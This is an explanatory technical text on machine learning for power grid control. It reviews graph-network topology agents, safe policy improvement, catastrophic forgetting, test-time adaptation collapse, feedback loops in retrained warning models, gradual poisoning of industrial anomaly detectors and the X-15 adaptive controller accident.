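In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) used the 14-substation grid, which has 20 lines, to test how well agents cope with line outages that never occurred in their training data. Two slow expert programs simulated the available actions. The "greedy" expert chose the action that minimised the highest line loading at that moment, and the N-1 expert chose the one that minimised the highest loading after the loss of any one line. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate these choices on the complete grid and six versions with one line missing, then tested them on outages of two other lines.

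De Jong and colleagues compared three kinds of network. A fully connected network gives each input its own weights, so a missing line appears as zeros in inputs that always held real values during training. A graph neural network updates the numbers for each piece of equipment from those of its neighbours, using the same weights throughout the grid, so a missing line only removes a connection. The usual version links only equipment on the same busbar or at opposite ends of a line. The third network also has links between the two busbars of a substation, because a switching action moves equipment from one to the other.

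The table shows how often each network chose the expert's action and how many simulated days its agent completed. In these runs, an opponent disconnected one of the two test lines for four hours, twice a day. The last column is for agents that first simulated their chosen action and did nothing if it would overload a line.

| Network | Expert's action, training layouts | Expert's action, new layouts | Days completed, no check | Days completed, simulated check |
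|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| Usual graph network | 73.0% | 61.1% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Graph network with busbar links | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Same, trained on the new layouts | – | 80.7% | 92.7% | 95.0% |

An agent that did nothing completed 54.2% of these days, the greedy expert 86.3% and the N-1 expert 93.1%. The fully connected network's accuracy fell by more than half on the new layouts, but its agent still completed most days. Often several actions would work, so an agent that chose differently from the expert did not necessarily fail.

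Without the check, the best graph network completed 88.0% of days with outages from the new layouts, while the same type of network trained on those layouts completed 92.7%. The first network did about as well on outages from its training layouts, completing 87.8% of days, but those outages were harder. An agent that did nothing completed only 46.6% of days with them. With the simulated check, training on the new layouts reduced failures from 8.5% of days to 5.0%. An operator who knows about an outage in advance therefore has good reason to retrain or fine-tune the agent in a simulator before it begins.

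The N-1 expert needs no retraining, because it simulates whatever layout it is given. It also completed more days than any agent in the table that had not trained on the new layouts. However, it is much slower, taking 4.7 seconds per decision, compared with 0.016 seconds for the best graph network with the check. The expert is still fast enough for five-minute steps on this grid, but a larger grid has far more actions to simulate. De Jong and colleagues also combined the two, using the expert only when a line exceeded its limit. This raised the share of days completed to 95.4% without training on the new layouts.

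The test covers only two new outages on one small grid. The researchers also chose the six training outages because the greedy expert could handle them well, so the results provide little evidence about outages that are difficult even for an expert.

### Learning the grid's response instead of the action

Taha and colleagues (2022) instead handled varying layouts with an agent that learns to predict line loadings, then uses the predictions to search through possible sequences of switching actions. In MDP terms, the agent learns part of P. If its predictions are accurate for the new layout, the search can find a suitable action even if no expert demonstrated one, but prediction errors may cause it to choose an unsuitable one.

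*Power Grid Congestion Management* (2022) criticises this search as inefficient because no learned policy guides it towards promising actions. With thousands of possible actions at each step, an unguided search can cover only a tiny share of the sequences. The paper proposes guiding the search with a learned policy, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. According to van der Sar and colleagues, such an agent won the 2022 competition. The agents in second and third place used no learning, so a learned policy needs to be compared with plain search as well as with doing nothing.

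Even a search depends on choices made for a particular grid. In Dogoulis and Cordy's experiments, the 36-substation grid has 66,978 possible actions, and many agents consider only a shortlist that engineers prepared through long simulations. The agent that won the 2023 competition used such a shortlist. Dogoulis and Cordy note that this agent can't run on another grid until someone generates a new shortlist, which takes a great deal of computation.

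### Moving a policy to a rewired or different network

More recent tests give mixed results. In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) trained policies to charge and discharge batteries on two simulated distribution networks, with 34 and 69 nodes. They then ran the policies, without retraining, on six rewired versions of each network. They scored the policies by the money they saved, as a percentage of what an optimiser with perfect knowledge of the day would save.

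The average score stayed close to the original on most rewired versions, at about 75% for the smaller network and 55% for the larger one. But one type of graph network fell from 73% to 56% and 54% on the two versions of the smaller network that had two changed connections in a branch.

Unlike de Jong and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for graph networks after rewiring. De Jong and colleagues removed whole lines from a grid with many alternative routes, while most of Gao and colleagues' rewirings moved one end of a connection to a nearby node. The layout probably mattered less in the rewiring experiment, so a policy without information about it could still do well. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024), a survey, reports that graph networks do better than fully connected ones on unseen layouts and grids of different sizes. The battery results are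 an exception.

Gao and colleagues also claim in their abstract that graph networks consistently reduced voltage violations, but their results contradict this. On the original 69-node network, the fully connected policy averaged 77 violations, and the three types of graph network averaged 54, 33 and 151. The type that averaged 151 failed to learn properly in one of five training runs.

A graph neural network can run on a power grid of a different size from the one it was trained on, unlike an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of inputs. But when Gao and colleagues moved policies between the 34-node and 69-node grids without retraining, savings fell markedly and voltage violations increased.

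*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its controller, which includes a filter that blocks unsafe actions, was trained on a 14-substation grid and then ran on a large competition grid without retraining. It lasted an average of 200 steps, but so did three simpler versions, including one with neither the filter nor the paper's two-level structure. All four probably reached the end of the test, which would have covered less than 17 hours of grid operation at five minutes per step. Survival therefore can't show which design transfers best. The highest line loading averaged 87% of the limit with the full design and 88% with the simplest one, a negligible difference.

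A policy can also adapt while it is in control. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) describes an algorithm that regulates voltage without being given the network's layout, ruling out layouts inconsistent with the measured voltages. In simulations of a 56-node network, it kept the voltage stable even though the layout was still very uncertain at the end. Good control doesn't always require a correct model, because different layouts may call for nearly the same action.

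None of these experiments used a live network. The 2024 survey lists the move from simulation to real operation as an open challenge, and GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's control room, has no learned policy.

### Safe policy improvement from logged data

Operators also have records of past decisions, which an engineer can use to improve a policy without exploring or relying on a simulator. The danger is that a rarely used action may look excellent by luck. Safe policy improvement deals with this by changing the policy only where the log contains enough evidence. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published a well-known version in 2019. For each state, it works as follows:

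1. Count how often the log contains each action.
2. If an action appears fewer than n_min times, keep its probability from the old policy.
3. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear often enough.

For example, suppose n_min is 50 and the log contains 1,000 cases of the same state, an overload on a certain line. An action succeeds if the overload clears within an hour.

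| Action | Cases | Successes | Success rate | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 590 | 413 | 70% | 59% | 0% |
| Open coupler 1 | 405 | 324 | 80% | 40.5% | 99.5% |
| Open coupler 2 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Choosing the action with the highest observed success rate would mean always opening coupler 2. But an action that works only 55% of the time will still succeed in all five of five trials about 5% of the time. If coupler 2's true success rate were 55%, always opening it would do much worse than the old policy, which succeeded in 74.2% of cases.

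The safe method leaves coupler 2 at 0.5% and moves the rest to coupler 1, for an estimated success rate of 80.1%. The improvement of 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2.7 to 9.1) comes entirely from moving 59% of cases between two actions with plenty of data.

For a full MDP, the guarantee has the form

value of new policy ≥ value of old policy − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

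The allowance ζ covers errors in the estimates. For a given estimated improvement, ζ shrinks as n_min grows, but a higher n_min leaves more of the old policy unchanged. ζ is larger when episodes have many steps, because errors in the estimated transitions accumulate.

The method needs a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees that 738 independent cases (ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)) are enough to estimate one success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Collecting that many for each of the 66,978 actions on the 36-substation grid would take about 49 million records of a single state. In practice, the method can only choose better among actions that operators already use often, so it can't discover a good layout that nobody has tried.

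The log must also record everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Suppose operators opened coupler 1 mainly after a factory phoned to say it was about to shut down. Demand would then fall whether or not they opened the coupler, and the 80% would be partly due to the shutdown. If the log doesn't include the calls, adding more records won't correct the estimate.

### When the environment has changed since the log

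The guarantee assumes that the new policy will run in the same MDP that produced the log. Suppose a line that carried power away from coupler 1 has since gone out of service, so opening that coupler now works only 50% of the time. If the other success rates stay the same, the old policy succeeds in about 62% of cases and the new one in about 50%, so the guarantee that the new policy will be at least nearly as good no longer holds. A larger log would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of the old success rates.

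Discarding the records from before the change removes the misleading evidence. But it also resets the counts to zero, so every action falls below n_min and the method returns the old policy, whose success rate has fallen from 74% to 62%. Safe policy improvement limits the loss relative to the old policy but doesn't show that the old policy is still safe.

An engineer may want to keep the records from parts of the network that the change didn't affect. In the earlier example with plans X and Y, the morning records still correctly describe how often each plan leads to a heavily loaded evening, and only the value of such an evening has changed. The engineer can therefore reuse the morning transitions but has to recalculate the values using new evening data or a simulation of the evening.

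## How an update can undo behaviour that was validated

A model that passed validation can lose some of the behaviour it was tested for when an engineer trains it on new data. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Unlike a forgetting factor, which deliberately discounts old data, it is unintended and can destroy knowledge that is still correct. For example, when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their stability network for a grid with a disconnected bus, the network became less accurate on the original grid, which had not changed.

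### Shared parameters and rare emergencies

A neural network uses the same parameters for many kinds of input, so correcting one output also changes others. With squared error, a small training step on a case x changes the output for another case x′ by approximately

change in f(x′) ≈ η · e · ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here η is the step size, e is the error on x, and ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output for x responds to each parameter. The change is zero only if ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′) are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. If they aren't, the step can make the output for x′ better or worse. Later steps repair any damage if cases like x′ keep appearing in the training data; otherwise the damage stays and can grow.

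Suppose a model correctly forecasts a city's midday demand as 500 megawatts, plus 100 in a severe cold spell. Over a mild winter, new rooftop solar panels reduce demand, and updates lower the model's base level to 450. Then a severe cold spell arrives, snow covers the panels, and demand reaches 600 again. The original model would have forecast this correctly, but the updated one forecasts 550. The updates left the extra 100 megawatts for cold spells unchanged because the recent data included no cold spells.

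An update is most likely to undo validated behaviour in rare emergencies, because recent data seldom includes them. If 1 case in 10,000 is an emergency and cases are independent, a batch of 1,000 recent cases has about a 90% chance of containing none. Real emergencies tend to cluster, which makes long calm periods even more likely. If one emergency appears in the batch, its loss has only a thousandth of the weight in the average. Error detectors can't reveal the damage during a calm period.

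### Replaying old data and protecting important weights

The simplest remedy is replay, in which the engineer keeps a sample of old cases and mixes them with the new ones during training, so that damage to old abilities increases the loss. A random sample can miss rare cases. If 10,000 old cases include 10 emergencies and the engineer keeps 500 cases at random, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains no emergencies. Keeping all 10 emergencies and sampling only the routine cases avoids this. The engineer also has to check that the old answers are still right, because replaying outdated ones would teach the model a relation that no longer holds.

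Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no old data during the update. It adds a penalty for changing parameters that were important to the old task:

penalty = c · Σ Fⱼ · (θⱼ − θⱼ*)², summed over all parameters j

θⱼ* is the parameter's value before the update, c sets the overall strength, and Fⱼ measures importance. Fⱼ comes from the Fisher information, which is roughly the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-likelihood to that parameter on the old data. If the new data alone would add a loss of (θⱼ − θⱼ,new)², the parameter moves a fraction 1/(1 + cFⱼ) of the way to its new value. With c = 0.5, a parameter with Fⱼ = 18 moves 10% of the way, and one with Fⱼ = 0.02 moves 99% of the way.

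EWC can also fail to protect behaviour in emergencies, because Fⱼ is an average over all cases. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is an emergency, and a parameter has a squared sensitivity of 100 in emergencies and zero otherwise. Its Fⱼ is only 0.01, so the update can move the parameter 99.5% of the way to the value that best fits the new data. Calculating Fⱼ separately for emergencies would protect the parameter much more strongly.

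Both remedies reduce forgetting but don't guarantee any level of performance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that models updated with them still need revalidation, and proposes certified limits on how far an update may move the parameters.

### PowerModelsGAT-AI

A test on simulated power grids shows how severe forgetting can be. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues, 2026) trained a graph neural network to solve the AC power flow, that is, to find the voltages and generator outputs for a given pattern of supply and demand. A conventional solver provided the correct answers. The base model learned from 12 standard test grids with 4 to 300 buses, using 2,000 scenarios per grid. The scenarios had random loads and generation and up to two lines or transformers out of service.

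The researchers then adapted this model to a grid with 1,354 buses, once with plain fine-tuning and once with EWC (c = 0.5) and a replay ratio of 0.3, drawing the old scenarios at random. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of each quantity's range. For the old grids, it gives the average increase in that error, in percentage points.

| Quantity | New grid, no update | New grid, plain fine-tuning | New grid, EWC and replay | Old grids, plain fine-tuning | Old grids, EWC and replay |
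|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage magnitude | 12.98% | 1.44% | 1.90% | +12.00 | +0.26 |
| Voltage angle | 11.96% | 0.61% | 0.68% | +138.23 | +0.12 |
| Active power | 20.79% | 0.42% | 0.45% | +1,891.82 | +1.25 |
| Reactive power | 1.61% | 0.15% | 0.17% | +103.79 | +1.54 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model was accurate on the new grid but useless on the old ones. Its average error in voltage angle on the old grids rose by about 74 degrees. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. An engineer who tested only on the new grid would have preferred this model, because it was slightly more accurate there than the version trained with EWC and replay.

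The remedies prevented almost all of this damage, but the remaining loss is larger than it looks. Ezeakunne and colleagues summarise it as error increases below 2%, measured in percentage points of each quantity's range, but the original errors were small. A version trained on all 13 grids from the start had an average active-power error of about 1.2% on the 12 old grids. If the base model was about as accurate, an increase of 1.25 points roughly doubled its error. The average increases are also below 2 points, but 6 of the 48 results for individual grids and quantities exceed that limit. The highest is 3.20 points, for reactive power on a 9-bus grid.

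The experiment tested EWC and replay only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also covered a single adaptation, whereas an operator might make dozens over a model's lifetime, and the small losses could add up. The old abilities in this test were whole grids, each with thousands of scenarios available for replay. The ability to handle a rare emergency on a single grid would be harder to protect, for the reasons given above.

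### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the updated model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases where this happens. For a forecast, the engineer first has to define "correct", for example as an error within 2% of demand.

Suppose an engineer tests both versions of a model on the same 10,000 cases. Errors fall from 500 to 400, but 150 of the cases are newly wrong:

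| | New model correct | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model correct** | 9,350 | 150 |
| **Old model wrong** | 250 | 250 |

The update fixed 250 errors and introduced 150. Accuracy rose from 95% to 96%, and the negative flip rate was 1.5%. If all errors are equally harmful, the update is an improvement. The gain is also very unlikely to be due to chance. If fixes and new errors were equally likely, a difference of 100 among 400 changed cases would be five standard deviations from zero.

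Suppose the test set contained 200 emergencies, the old model handled 190 of them correctly, and all 150 negative flips are emergencies. If the 250 fixes are all routine cases, accuracy on routine cases rises from 95.0% to 97.6%, while accuracy on emergencies falls from 95% to 20%. Overall accuracy is still 96%. The update does more harm than good if an error in an emergency does more than 250/150, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a routine error. On a power grid, that ratio could be in the thousands.

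The engineer therefore has to compare the two versions case by case and examine the negative flips. A regression test can do this automatically for a fixed set of important cases. The comparison covers only the conditions in the test set. If none of the 10,000 cases is an emergency, the same update could show few negative flips and still fail in the next emergency.

### Updates and what operators have learned to expect

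Negative flips can also cause harm through the people who use a model. Operators who work with a model for months learn when to trust it and when to check its advice, and an update can make that knowledge wrong.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues ran experiments in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendations. An update that made the system more accurate could still lower the team's performance if the new errors fell where people had learned to trust it. The researchers also retrained models for three high-stakes classification tasks and found that ordinary training didn't preserve the old models' correct answers. They proposed an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model had handled correctly, which trades some accuracy for fewer of these errors, known as negative flips.

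An invented example shows how a more accurate tool can make a team worse. Suppose 60% of a tool's cases are ordinary overloads, on which it is always right, and 40% are voltage problems, on which it is right half the time, so its accuracy is 80%. Operators accept its advice on overloads and solve the voltage problems themselves, with 90% success, so the team is right in 96% of cases. An update then makes the tool right on 90% of overloads and 95% of voltage problems, which raises its accuracy to 92%. If the operators keep their habits, the team's success rate falls to 90%. Even if they learn to accept its advice on voltage problems, the team reaches only 92%, because they cannot tell which advice on overloads is wrong.

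More recent evidence shows that negative flips can accumulate in a model that seems to be improving. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested an image classifier that kept adapting while in use. Over 20 passes through a set of distorted images, its accuracy averaged 52.8%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation, yet its negative flips increased throughout. A person working with such a system would have to keep relearning which of its answers to trust. But the study included no users, so it didn't measure the effect on a team.

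The experiments on teams apply only partly to control rooms. They used simple tasks in which people could learn the system's weaknesses over many decisions. Grid operators are trained specialists who may see a particular emergency once in several years, so they might have few expectations for an update to break. But they might also take years to notice that the tool's behaviour in that emergency has changed. The evaluation of GridOptions with eight senior operators didn't test an update. TenneT intends to go through new switching plans with operators before adding them to the shortlist, so operators would at least know what had changed. It is harder to tell them what has changed in a neural network, because nobody can list in advance every case in which its output will differ.

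### Adaptation without labels

Replay and comparisons of errors need correct answers, which often arrive late or not at all. Test-time adaptation updates a model in use from its inputs alone. One widely used method, Tent, does this by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the model assigns to class k. For two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Minimising entropy therefore makes the model more confident. Tent changes only the parameters that rescale and shift the features inside the network, so that a small amount of data is enough.

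Minimising the entropy of a model's predictions can help when most of them are already right, because the adjustments that make clear cases more certain may also move doubtful ones to the correct class. But the method reinforces wrong predictions in the same way as right ones. A model can even reach zero entropy by giving every input the same class with complete confidence. Its confidence can therefore rise while its accuracy falls, and an operator without labels might mistake the failure for an improvement.

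### Collapse over long runs

Short tests can miss this failure. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) compared adaptation methods on image classification with gradually changing distortions, such as fog turning into rain. Each run had 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation.

The table gives average accuracy on the usual test and on long runs of similar difficulty:

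| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Normalisation recalculated for each batch | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA, which minimises entropy but skips uncertain or repetitive cases, more than doubled the accuracy on the shorter test but was almost always wrong over the long runs. EATA adds a penalty for moving the parameters away from their original values, which prevented collapse in these runs. With a different kind of network, a vision transformer, EATA also collapsed, and its accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

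RDumb uses ETA's method but restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. This change alone raised accuracy over the long runs from 1.1% to 38.9%. Resets do little harm because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then slowly gets worse. Press and colleagues also found that the size of the parameters kept growing during a collapse, but the rapid growth came only after accuracy had fallen, so it would have been a poor warning sign.

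Resets also benefit a safety-critical system by regularly returning it to the validated version, but they are not evidence that the versions between resets are safe. If conditions have changed permanently, each reset brings back the original model's errors until the model adapts again.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Many use two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on altered versions of the same input, and the teacher follows the student slowly:

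teacher = β · previous teacher + (1 − β) · student

β is usually 0.999, which gives the teacher a memory of about 1,000 steps, calculated as for a forgetting factor. After 5,000 steps, the original parameters account for less than 1% of the teacher. By then, errors the student has learned have entered the teacher, which passes them back to the student.

Sójka and colleagues tested four such methods on five long image benchmarks with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 combinations, the adapted model was at least one percentage point less accurate than the original. When they froze the teacher (β = 1), this happened in only 3, and the negative flip rate stayed stable instead of rising. However, freezing the teacher limits how far the student can adapt. In the example with 52.8% accuracy, freezing reduced it to 35.4%.

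The best setting also depended on how long the test lasted. A teacher with β = 0.9999 did better than a frozen teacher over 20 passes through one dataset but much worse over 100 passes. An operator who tests a system for a month can't assume it will behave the same way after a year.

The 2023 reset method was still competitive in these tests. With batches of 64 images, it had the highest average accuracy of all the methods compared, at 53.3%, against 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With batches of 10, the frozen teacher was more accurate, at 48.8% against 46.2%, and on one dataset the reset method did worse than no adaptation.

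### Fault detection across a fleet of pumps

Test-time adaptation can help with infrastructure, despite the image results. In *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, Sun, Ammann and colleagues found clear gains in detecting leaking seals on industrial pumps that had only a few months of records. They trained a network on a year of healthy data from one pump to reproduce its sensor readings. The software raises an alarm when the network reproduces new readings badly.

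A change in operating conditions can trigger the same alarm as a fault. Adapting the network to recent data reduces these false alarms, but it can also train the network to treat a leak as normal. Sun and colleagues therefore split the inputs into two groups. Control variables, such as speed, flow and suction pressure, describe how the pump is being run, while the pressures and temperatures at the seals show its condition. They froze the original network and added a small module that corrects its predictions using only the control variables. The module is first trained on the new pump's healthy data, and after that only its normalisation changes with each batch.

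They tested this on four other pumps, two of them at a different station, with seven recorded seal faults. A fault counted as detected if the software raised an alarm in the 14 days before the recorded date.

| Method | Faults detected | False-alarm rates on the four pumps |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3 of 7 | 15%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Normalisation adapted to all inputs | 1 of 7 | 3%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
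| Alignment with MMD | 3 of 7 | 5%, 1%, 1%, 0% |
| Control variables only | 7 of 7 | 2%, 0%, 1%, 7% |

The network that adapted to all inputs raised fewer false alarms but missed two faults that the original network had detected. These are the worst kind of negative flip, because the system's purpose is to detect faults. The restricted method avoided both misses and, 19 months after the initial adaptation, detected one leak 9 days in advance.

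The pump test differs from the image experiments partly in what the update can change. Tent and ETA keep adjusting parameters based on their own predictions, so errors can build up. The pump method recalculates its normalisation from each batch and leaves the trained parameters alone. The method in the image test that also only recalculates normalisation didn't collapse either. Freezing the original pump network also keeps a fixed reference, as freezing the teacher did in the 2026 experiments. Those experiments support keeping a fixed reference, but they used only images and didn't involve detecting a fault hidden in the data used for adaptation.

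Seven faults are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even if the true rate were 65%, the method would detect all seven about 5% of the time. Two of the detections came only one day before the recorded fault. One of these and another detection, 14 days ahead, were on the pump where the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. A detector that raises many false alarms will sometimes raise one shortly before a fault by chance. The false-alarm rates come from only one or two healthy months per pump.

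The method also assumes that a change in the control variables is harmless. If a control system speeds up a pump to compensate for a leak, the leak affects the inputs the module adapts to, and the correction could hide the leak.

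## How a learning system can distort its own data or become unstable

A model that advises operators influences the data that engineers later use to retrain it. If a warning leads operators to prevent an overload, the records show no overload. Retraining on those records alone treats the warning as a false alarm, so the model can stop giving correct warnings.

### Warnings that erase their own evidence

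Suppose a combination of high wind and low demand occurs on 100 evenings a year and causes an overload on 80% of them if operators do nothing. A model has learned this from records made before its deployment. It gives a warning whenever it estimates that the probability of an overload exceeds 30%. Operators act on every warning, and their actions prevent 90% of the overloads.

In the first year, the model warns on all 100 evenings. Operators prevent 72 of the 80 overloads, so the records show only 8. An engineer then retrains the model at the end of each year, and the result depends on how much history the training data include:

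| | Latest year only | All records |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before deployment | 80% (80 of 100) | 80% (80 of 100) |
| Overloads in year 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Estimate after first retraining | 8% (8 of 100) | 44% (88 of 200) |
| Warnings in year 2 | None | Every evening |
| Overloads in year 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Estimate after second retraining | 80% (80 of 100) | 32% (96 of 300) |

If the model is retrained on only the latest year's data, the warnings stop in the second year and overloads rise tenfold. The model relearns the original relation from those overloads, so the warnings return in the third year and the cycle repeats. Retraining on all the records only delays the problem. The third retraining lowers the estimate to 26%, and the warnings stop in the fourth year.

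Time-adaptive learning doesn't avoid the loop either. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the estimate would fall below 30% after about 59 evenings with warnings. It would then stay close to 30%, because new overloads during any stretch without warnings would raise it again. Overloads would settle at about 30 per 100 evenings, compared with 8 for a model that nobody updated. The adaptive model would look well calibrated, since it would predict a risk of about 30% and about 30% of evenings would end in an overload.

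A false alarm can also lead to data that appears to confirm it. After a warning about a transformer, inspectors may look more closely and record a minor defect that they would otherwise have ignored. When the model is retrained on that record, the false alarm counts as a correct warning.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital data provide some evidence of such feedback. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database in which repeated updates could increase the false-positive rate even when the AUC appeared stable. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

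Suppose a model gives four sound transformers failure risks of 10%, 20%, 35% and 45%, and two faulty ones 60% and 80%. If an update raises every estimate by 10 percentage points, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. But with an alarm threshold of 50%, the false-alarm rate rises from zero to one in four.

The hospital study also found that retraining on the full history was more robust than updating incrementally on recent data, which fits the overload example. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model's influence on care reduced its predictive accuracy over time.

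These results can't show how large the effect would be on a power grid, because that depends on how often operators follow the warnings and how well their actions work. If operators in the overload example acted on only half of the warnings, the records would show 44 overloads, and the model would keep warning even if it were retrained on the latest year alone. The warnings would stop only if operators acted on more than about 69% of them. Retraining is therefore more likely to remove correct warnings from a model that operators trust than from one they often ignore.

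### Correcting the records

An engineer can't correct for interventions that nobody recorded, so the log needs to include each action, its time and its reason. The simplest correction is to leave out cases where operators acted. This removes the misleading labels, but if operators act on every warning, it also removes every recent case of the dangerous pattern.

For line overloads, an engineer can make a better correction with a physical model of the grid. The engineer takes the recorded demand and generation and calculates the line loadings as if the operators had left the coupler closed. If the model is accurate, this recovers the 72 overloads that the operators prevented. No such calculation is possible for a transformer that the operator has replaced.

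Another remedy is to withhold some warnings at random, or to hide the model's output from operators for whole periods. In the example, withholding 10% of the warnings gives 10 evenings a year without intervention, about 8 of them with an overload. The risk estimated from these evenings has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and withholding the warnings causes about 7 extra overloads a year. An operator could accept the extra overloads if they only cost money, but not if they could cause a blackout.

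Causal correction uses evenings when operators did not act. If they act on 90% of evenings regardless of the danger, the engineer can give each remaining evening ten times the weight. In practice, operators are more likely to ignore a warning when the grid looks safe, so the remaining evenings understate the risk. As with the factory's phone calls earlier, the correction works only if the log contains whatever influenced the operators' choice. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) covers a similar problem in medicine, where treatment makes a risk model harder to monitor.

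### Gradual poisoning of an anomaly detector

People can also distort training data on purpose. Industrial plants can use anomaly detectors to notice cyberattacks, such as one that fakes a water level reading to hide an overflowing tank. One common type of detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the plant's readings and reconstructs them. Like the pump network described earlier, it raises an alarm when it reconstructs new readings badly.

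Engineers typically retrain such detectors on recent data. Someone who controls some of the inputs could therefore try to gradually shift what the detector classifies as normal until a harmful reading no longer triggers an alarm. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

Two studies from 2020 reached different conclusions about how well these detectors resist poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* tested a detector on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset, and the paper suggests that such detectors are more robust than malware detectors or image classifiers. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* reported that an attacker could make a periodically retrained detector miss specific attacks. The earlier result therefore shows resistance only to the poisoning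 methods tested.

The later study also found that the poisoning had little effect on other normal operation, so a routine test on ordinary data might not reveal it. The attack is still difficult because the poisoned readings must themselves avoid triggering an alarm. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT, but it contaminates a training set offline, so it doesn't test how damage builds up over repeated updates.

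Because the attack is gradual, limiting the size of each update is not enough on its own. If every monthly update can widen the accepted range by 1%, the range can grow by 27% in two years. Engineers can also measure the total change from the original validated version and test each new version on stored examples of attacks. Physical checks help too. The change in a tank's water level has to match the difference between inflow and outflow, so an attacker would need to falsify several readings consistently.

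### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

In a control loop, the system's actions affect its data within seconds, so a badly adjusted system can become physically unstable. Aerospace engineers encountered this problem with the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Its control surfaces had almost no air to push against at the top of its climb, but they quickly became effective again during re-entry.

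One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain. The gain is the number of degrees a control surface moves for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. A low gain damps the rotation too slowly in thin air, while a high gain makes the surfaces overcorrect in dense air, so that the aircraft oscillates.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set the gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Pilots rated this aircraft about the same as the two with fixed gains in most phases of flight, and better at high altitude and during re-entry. But the gain was often wrong:

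- When the aircraft barely moved, slack in the mechanical controls hid the effect of small corrections. The gain drifted above the safe level, and the controls shook once a larger motion took up the slack. Engineers largely cured the shaking before flight.
- Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could resemble the oscillation, so the MH-96 sometimes lowered the gain when it should have stayed high.
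- Large commands could push the electronics to their limits and mask the oscillation. The gain then kept rising until the loop became unstable. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

The MH-96 relied on one signal as its evidence of instability, and other causes could change that signal.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the timeline of the X-15-3's 65th flight, flown by Major Michael J. Adams. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor drive of a wing-tip experiment began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system, and the disturbance continued for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. It came out of the spin at 10:34:30 in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control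 surfaces to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

NASA (2015) describes the electrical fault as the event that started the accident and the controller as a contributor. The experiment had flown only at lower altitudes, and the designers assumed that it would be safe higher up. The causes Barshi and colleagues list include management's failure to require environmental testing and the failure of the aircraft's design and ground control to alert the pilot. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunctions.

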